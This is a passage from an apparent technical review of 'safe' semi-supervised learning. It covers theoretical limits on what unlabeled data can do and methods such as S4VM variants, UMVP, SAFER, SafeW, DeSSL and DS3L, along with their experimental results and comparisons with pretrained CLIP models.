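The low-density assumption can fail even when each class forms a single, simple cluster. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gives an example where the two classes follow bell curves of equal size and width, with centers two standard deviations apart. The best boundary lies halfway between the centers, where the combined data are densest. In another example, one curve is wider than the other, and a boundary through the sparsest point between the classes makes about a quarter more errors than the best boundary.

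Ben-David and colleagues also asked how many labels unlabeled data could save if the learner assumed nothing about the labels. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of how the unlabeled points were distributed, which is more than any finite sample could provide. When the distribution was smooth and the rule to be learned was a simple one on a line, such as "positive above a threshold", this knowledge reduced the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2.

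They conjectured that the same holds for other kinds of rules. In *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (2013), Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi proved a slightly different version of the conjecture for sets of rules with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. They also showed that it fails for some more complex sets.

*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) distinguishes guarantees that unlabeled data can confirm from those it cannot. In one example, there are a million possible points, and all but at most 1,000 have the same label. If every point is equally likely to appear, a learner that always predicts the most common label in its training data has an error rate on the order of one in a thousand, even with a single labeled example. If the exceptions appear far more often than other points, its error rate can be much higher. The learner needs roughly 1,000 unlabeled examples,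 the square root of a million, to tell whether it can rely on the low error rate.

A sequel, *Relatively Smart II* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026), showed that unlabeled data can replace labels when the goal is to match guarantees of this kind. A supervised learner that doesn't know the distribution may need close to $m^2$ labels to come within a constant factor of the best error rate that can be confirmed from unlabeled data for a learner with $m$ labels. A semi-supervised learner can do it with $m$ labels and on the order of $m^2$ unlabeled examples. For $m = 100$, that means 100 labels and on the order of 10,000 unlabeled examples.

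The method that achieves this is impractical to compute. Dughmi and Pour also proved that no efficient general-purpose method can save nearly as many labels if it can use the set of rules only by finding which rule best fits a given labeled sample.

These results assume that the true labels follow a rule from a known set. Unlabeled data cannot confirm that assumption, or the one behind S4VM, because the points look the same whatever their labels are.

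### Safe gains with a different loss

Krijthe and Loog's impossibility theorem does not cover the squared loss $(1 - y f(x))^2$, which least-squares classifiers minimize. This loss is not decreasing, because it also penalizes points too far on the correct side. An unlabeled point with a score of 2 has a squared loss of 1 if its label is positive and 9 if it is negative. Lowering the score to 1.5 reduces the loss whichever label is true, to 0.25 or 6.25 respectively.

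Krijthe and Loog use this property to build a safe classifier. For each possible $w$, they find the labeling that maximizes the change in loss, $D$, then choose the $w$ with the lowest worst case. They also allow fractional labels, such as 70 percent positive. The supervised classifier always has $D = 0$, so the chosen classifier's loss is never higher than the supervised one's. If the objective is strictly convex and every unlabeled point has a supervised score above 1 or below −1, the total loss is certain to fall.

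The guarantee requires no assumption about the true labels, but it covers the loss rather than accuracy. In the example, the classifier predicts "positive" both before and after the change. Krijthe and Loog acknowledge that such reductions in loss may not improve classification, though they cite their earlier experiments in which the approach did improve performance.

### Removing the bias from unlabeled data

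Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, use a looser definition of safety. They call a method safe if its theoretical guarantees are similar to or stronger than those of supervised training. Their method, DeSSL, modifies the objective that many semi-supervised methods for deep networks minimize. That objective adds a term $H$ for each unlabeled example, such as the loss under the label that the model itself considers most likely. DeSSL subtracts the average of the same term over the labeled examples:

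$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{\text{labeled}} L(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\mu}{u}\sum_{\text{unlabeled}} H(x_j) - \frac{\mu}{l}\sum_{\text{labeled}} H(x_i).$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss on a labeled example, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the unlabeled data. If chance alone decides which examples have labels, the two averages of $H$ have the same expected value, so they cancel out on average. The objective then equals the true expected loss on average for any fixed model and any $\mu$, as the supervised objective does. This condition concerns how people collected the labels, not where the class boundary lies, so a project can meet it by choosing at random which examples to label. The condition rules out cases in which the unlabeled data contain classes that have no labeled examples.

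The subtraction can also make the estimate of the loss more precise. At the best value of $\mu$, the estimate's variance is that of the supervised estimate multiplied by $1 - \frac{u}{n}\rho^2$, where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\rho$ is the correlation between $L$ and $H$. If 90 percent of the examples are unlabeled and the correlation is 0.5, the variance falls by 22.5 percent. But finding the best $\mu$ requires estimating how $L$ and $H$ vary together, and Schmutz and colleagues got unsatisfactory results when they did this with few labels. If $\mu$ is more than twice its best value, the variance is higher than without unlabeled data. Even at the best value, a particular trained model can be less accurate than the supervised one.

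In their experiments, the correction helped most where unlabeled data had done harm. On DermaMNIST, a set of medical images dominated by one class, they trained networks with 1,000 labels and averaged accuracy over the classes. Supervised training reached 26.9 percent. Adding the unlabeled images with the network's own guesses as labels lowered this to 22.0 percent, and the corrected version raised it to 28.8 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images, they used 4,000 labels. Supervised training reached 87.3 percent, an existing semi-supervised method called FixMatch reached 95.5 percent, and their corrected version of FixMatch reached 95.4 percent.

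## From S4VM to other measures, weak labels and deep networks

S4VM's theorem is about the number of correct labels, so it protects accuracy and no other measure. Suppose 10 of 100 documents are relevant to a search. A supervised classifier flags 20 documents, 8 of them relevant, so it makes 14 mistakes and its accuracy is 86 percent. A classifier that flags nothing makes 10 mistakes, so its accuracy is 90 percent, but it finds none of the relevant documents.

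### Other performance measures

Li, Kwok and Zhou (2016), in *Towards Safe Semi-Supervised Learning for Multivariate Performance Measures*, adapted the maximin rule to three measures that suit such tasks:

- Top-k precision is the share of positives among the $k$ highest-ranked points.
- The F1 score is twice the number of correctly flagged positives, divided by the number of flagged points plus the number of actual positives. In the example, it is 53 percent for the first classifier and 0 for the second.
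- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative.

Their method, UMVP, combines the predictions $y_1, \dots, y_b$ of several semi-supervised learners. With $y_0$ as the baseline's prediction and "perf" as the chosen measure, it looks for

$$\max_{y}\ \min_{\alpha}\ \sum_{i=1}^{b}\alpha_i\big[\text{perf}(y, y_i) - \text{perf}(y_0, y_i)\big],$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The minimum puts all the weight on the learner under which $y$ gains least, so this is S4VM's worst-case rule without the extra penalty for new mistakes. If one learner is right about every point, an exact solution is at least as good as the baseline on the chosen measure.

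Exact solutions are hard to find because these measures depend on all the points jointly, so UMVP reverses the order of the two steps. It first searches for the weights that minimize the best achievable gain, then returns the best prediction for those weights. For top-k precision, that prediction ranks the points by the learners' weighted votes. The reversal weakens the guarantee, because a prediction that gains on the weighted average can still lose to the baseline if one particular learner is right.

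Li and colleagues tested UMVP on ten data sets of 1,500 to 72,309 examples, with 1 percent of the examples labeled. The baseline was an SVM that optimizes the chosen measure directly. UMVP used five S3VMs selected from 20 random starts. The table shows the number of data sets on which each method was significantly better or worse than the baseline.

| Method | Better: top-k precision / F1 / AUC | Worse: top-k precision / F1 / AUC |
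|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 2 / 8 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 6 |
| S4VM | 4 / 8 / 6 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Learners with equal weights | 6 / 8 / 7 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| UMVP | 6 / 8 / 8 | 0 / 1 / 0 |

S4VM did worst on the adult-a data set, where it cut AUC from 86.8 to 76.4 percent and F1 from 63.1 to 59.9. UMVP kept AUC at 86.8, but its F1 score of 62.2 was still significantly below the baseline. On the ethn data set, S4VM raised F1 from 78.0 to 81.7 but cut AUC from 88.8 to 79.7, while UMVP improved both.

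The worst-case weights seem to matter, since equal weights led to five significant losses and UMVP had one. But Li and colleagues repeated each experiment only ten times, so an average loss is significant in a paired t-test only if it exceeds about 0.7 standard deviations of the individual differences, roughly twice the threshold in the S4VM experiments.

### Regression as a projection

S4VM's theorem requires one candidate to label every point correctly. Li, Zha and Zhou (2017), in *Learning Safe Prediction for Semi-Supervised Regression*, found a weaker condition for regression, which predicts numbers such as house prices. Their method, SAFER, requires only that the true values be a weighted average of the base learners' predictions, with non-negative weights that add up to 1 and need not be known.

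Let $f_0$ be the baseline's predictions for all the unlabeled points and $f_1, \dots, f_b$ those of the base learners. SAFER maximizes the worst-case reduction in squared error over all the allowed weights. For any given weights, the best prediction is the weighted average itself. Once this is substituted into the maximin problem, what remains is

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{b}\alpha_i f_i - f_0\Big\|^2.$$

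SAFER thus returns the weighted average closest to the baseline, which is the projection of the baseline onto the set of possible averages. That set is a line segment with two learners and usually a triangle with three.

Suppose there are two unlabeled points, the baseline predicts $(0, 0)$, and two learners predict $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The point closest to the baseline on the segment between the learners' predictions is $(1, 1)$. Replacing the baseline prediction with this point reduces the summed squared error from 4 to 2 if the truth is $(2, 0)$, and from 2 to 0 if the truth is $(1, 1)$. The reduction is at least 2 for any other truth on the segment.

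The reason is a property of projections onto convex sets. If $\bar f$ is the projection and the truth $f^*$ lies in the set, then

$$\|f_0 - f^*\|^2 \ \ge\ \|f_0 - \bar f\|^2 + \|\bar f - f^*\|^2.$$

The squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance the prediction moved. If the baseline is already a weighted average of the learners, the prediction doesn't change.

When the truth lies outside the set, the projection can increase the error. In the example, if the baseline's $(0, 0)$ was correct, the error rises from 0 to 2. Li and colleagues prove that, for predictions scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mean squared error can rise by at most twice the average absolute gap between the truth and the best weighted average. This limit is loose, since a gap of 0.1 on every point would allow an increase of 0.2, about six times the baseline's average error in their tests with ten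 labels.

The geometry gives a tighter bound. If the prediction moves a distance $d$ and the truth lies a distance $r$ outside the set, the summed squared error rises by at most $2dr - d^2$, which never exceeds $r^2$. If the gap is 0.1 on every point, the mean squared error can rise by at most 0.01. The example reaches this bound, because $r^2$ and the increase are both 2.

Li and colleagues tested SAFER on ten data sets, with three self-training methods as base learners, against a baseline that predicted the value of the nearest labeled example. SAFER was significantly better than the baseline on six data sets with five labels and on seven with ten labels, and it was never significantly worse. A plain average of the same three learners was significantly worse than the baseline on two data sets with five labels and on two with ten. With ten labels, however, the plain average had a slightly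 lower average error (0.026) than SAFER (0.027), and the baseline's was 0.034.

One nearest neighbor is a weak baseline. Two of the base learners used three neighbors, which smooths out noise even without unlabeled data, so some of the gain may not come from the unlabeled points.

### SafeW and other kinds of weak labels

*A General Formulation for Safely Exploiting Weakly Supervised Data* (Guo and Li, 2018) extended the projection idea to other loss functions, to classification and to other kinds of imperfect labels. Its method, SafeW, guarantees a loss no higher than the baseline's if the ground truth is an allowed weighted average of the base learners' predictions. Otherwise, the loss can exceed the baseline's by at most $2\eta\|\varepsilon\|_1$, where $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the ground truth and the best allowed average, and $\eta$ is the limit on how steeply the loss can change.

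SafeW also restricts the weights. If the truth is a weighted average of the learners, the weights and the learners' agreement with each other determine how well each learner matches the truth. SafeW excludes weights that imply a match below a chosen threshold. A smaller set of averages leaves fewer bad cases to guard against, so the prediction can move further from the baseline, but the truth is also more likely to fall outside the set.

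Guo and Li describe their condition as looser than S4VM's, which is true for regression but not for classification when each learner outputs labels of $+1$ or $-1$. A weighted average of such labels equals $+1$ or $-1$ only if all the learners with positive weight agree. The average therefore matches the true label at every point only if each of those learners does too, which is S4VM's condition.

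They tested semi-supervised learning on eight regression data sets with ten labels each. SafeW was significantly better than the nearest-neighbor baseline on six and not significantly different on the other two. Its mean squared error averaged 0.028, compared with 0.035 for the baseline, 0.030 for SAFER and 0.029 for a plain average of the learners. The plain average was significantly worse than the baseline on one data set.

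Guo and Li also tested domain adaptation, which adds labeled data from a related but different source. On three of six tasks of sorting newsgroup posts by topic, pooling the two sources was significantly worse than using the target data alone. SafeW was significantly better than that baseline on five tasks and worse on none, and raised average accuracy from 78.8 to 83.0 percent. In another experiment, the learners were given training labels that were wrong 10 to 40 percent of the time. The other methods often did worse than an SVM trained only on the reliable labels, especially at high error rates, but SafeW did not. *Towards Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* (Li, Guo and Zhou, 2021) also covered labels that are too coarse, such as one label for a whole image instead of one for each object.

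Wei, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Learning safe multi-label prediction for weakly labeled data*, had already used a maximin rule for examples with several labels, some of them missing, such as a photograph tagged "sky" but not "cloud" or "flower". Their method maximizes the worst-case F1 score or top-k precision, whereas UMVP and SafeW maximize the gain over a baseline. A prediction with a better worst case can still score below the baseline. If the baseline would score 90 percent under one possible truth and 50 under another, a prediction that scores 60 under both has the better worst case, but scores 30 points lower than the baseline if the first is true.

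### DS3L: unlabeled data with unknown classes

All these methods combine the finished predictions of other models. Deep neural networks posed a further problem, because people often train them on images from the web, which may show things outside the labeled classes. *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with DS3L, a method that gives less weight to unlabeled examples that seem harmful.

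For a network with parameters $\theta$ and $n$ labeled examples, DS3L solves two nested problems:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i;\hat\theta(\alpha)), y_i\big), \quad \hat\theta(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i;\theta), y_i\big) + \sum_{j} w(x_j;\alpha)\,\Omega(x_j;\theta).$$

The inner problem, on the right, trains the network. Its second sum runs over the unlabeled examples, and $\Omega$ penalizes the network if its prediction for an image changes when random noise is added. The function $w$, with parameters $\alpha$, weights each unlabeled example. The outer problem adjusts $\alpha$ so that the trained network has a low loss on the labeled examples.

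Solving the inner problem for every change of $\alpha$ would take too long, so DS3L alternates between updating the network and updating $\alpha$. It updates the network by one step, measures the labeled loss, and calculates how that loss would have changed with different weights on the unlabeled examples. The update to $\alpha$ tends to raise an unlabeled example's weight if the example pushed the network in a direction that also lowers the labeled loss, and to reduce it if the example pushed the other way. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

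In one experiment, Guo and colleagues labeled ten images of each of six handwritten digits and added 30,000 unlabeled images, some showing the other four digits. In another, they labeled 400 images for each of the six animal classes in CIFAR-10 and added 20,000 unlabeled images, some showing vehicles. When 40 percent of the unlabeled images came from classes with no labeled images, many existing methods were less accurate than a network trained on the labeled images alone. DS3L was more accurate than that network even when more than 60 percent came from such classes.

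The learned weights also helped distinguish known-class images from unknown-class ones. In the CIFAR-10 test with 60 percent unknown classes, a ranking by the supervised network's confidence put an unknown-class image above a known-class one in 15.0 percent of pairs, compared with 10.5 percent for the DS3L ranking.

### What DS3L's theorems guarantee

According to the abstract, DS3L is in theory never worse than learning from labeled data alone. The safety theorem behind this claim covers only the average loss on the labeled training examples. The theorem's supervised model has, by definition, the lowest such loss, so DS3L can at best tie. It can tie if the weights can all be zero, because the inner problem is then ordinary supervised training.

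A tie on the training examples is weak evidence about new data, as the three boundaries in the square of four clumps showed. The outer problem has a related weakness because it reuses the examples that the network trains on. Once the network fits all of those examples whatever the weights are, the labeled loss no longer helps to tell good weights from bad ones.

A separate theorem does cover new data. It compares the weights that DS3L learns with the best possible weights. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the difference in expected loss is no more than

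$$\frac{3L + \sqrt{4d\ln n + 8\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in the weighting function and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with them. The advantage of this bound is that $d$ is typically in the hundreds, while the network itself has millions of parameters. If zero weights are allowed, the best weights are at least as good as supervised training, so the bound also limits how far DS3L can fall below the baseline on new data.

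At realistic sizes, that limit is too high to be useful. With $d = 100$ and the 2,400 labels of the CIFAR-10 experiment, it exceeds 1.1 at 95 percent confidence, so it doesn't constrain a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. Lowering it to 0.1 would require more than half a million labels. The evidence that DS3L is safe on new data therefore comes from its experiments.

### A better test of unknown classes

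"Safe" has kept its meaning in this research, but the methods now focus on filtering. The 2023 paper *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* describes most of them as first identifying data from unknown classes and then dealing with it.

In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025), He, Dong and colleagues, including Lan-Zhe Guo, criticized how DS3L and similar methods had been tested. Those experiments kept the total number of unlabeled images fixed. In DS3L's CIFAR-10 test, as the share from unknown classes rose to 60 percent, the number from known classes fell from 20,000 to 8,000, so accuracy could have dropped because there were fewer useful images. This weakens the claim that unknown classes caused the whole decline, but a shortage of useful images does not easily explain why a method would do worse than a baseline that uses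 no unlabeled images.

He and colleagues kept the known-class images constant, added unknown-class images, and compared each method's average accuracy over three runs with that of a supervised network. On CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, 1 of 15 methods fell below this baseline with no unknown classes, and 6 did with all of them added. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels, the number rose from 6 of 14 methods to all 14, including five designed to withstand unknown classes. They did not test DS3L.

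Some of these losses were tiny, such as 42.0 percent accuracy against a baseline of 42.2. Others were severe, as when a method called FreeMatch fell from 76.0 to 44.0 percent on CIFAR-10, where the baseline reached 61.7. Unknown classes occasionally helped. A moderate number of images from one unknown class raised FixMatch from 61.2 to 71.0 percent.

### Pretrained models as the new baseline

Large pretrained models have changed what can be achieved with few labels. In *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (2025), Lv, Zhu and colleagues, including Li and Guo, compared semi-supervised methods with CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions. They adapted CLIP to each task using only labeled examples, mainly through PromptSRC, which learns a small set of prompts.

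On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, FixMatch reached 71.5 percent accuracy with labels for 10 percent of the images, while PromptSRC reached 74.0 percent with labels for only 2 percent. Semi-supervised learning still did better on very small images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, FixMatch reached 95.7 percent with 4,000 labels, and PromptSRC reached 93.9 percent.

Lv and colleagues also compared methods on a harder task, in which half the classes have no labels and the model must classify images from those classes too. The table shows accuracy in percent on known and new classes. NACH is a 2022 method by Guo, Li and others, and OwMatch+ is more recent.

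| Method | CIFAR-100: known / new | ImageNet-100: known / new |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 39.6 / 23.5 | 65.8 / 36.7 |
| DS3L | 55.1 / 23.7 | 71.2 / 32.5 |
| NACH | 68.7 / 47.0 | 91.0 / 75.5 |
| OwMatch+ | 80.1 / 63.9 | 91.5 / 79.6 |
| CLIP with PromptSRC | 73.0 / 63.2 | 91.7 / 89.5 |

DS3L beat FixMatch on the known classes, which it was designed for, but later methods did much better on both known and unknown classes. Work on this task continues outside the group, for example in *SECOS* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

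CLIP has the advantage of a huge pretraining set in this comparison, which does not test whether unlabeled data would improve it further. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) reports that pretrained vision models can still benefit from unlabeled data, but need a method designed for them. Its method combines the predictions of several pretrained models to label the unlabeled images, then uses these labels to fine-tune a small part of the parameters. The supervised baseline for such methods is a pretrained model fine-tuned on the labeled data alone, which is much harder to beat than the SVMs and small networks in the group's earlier tests.
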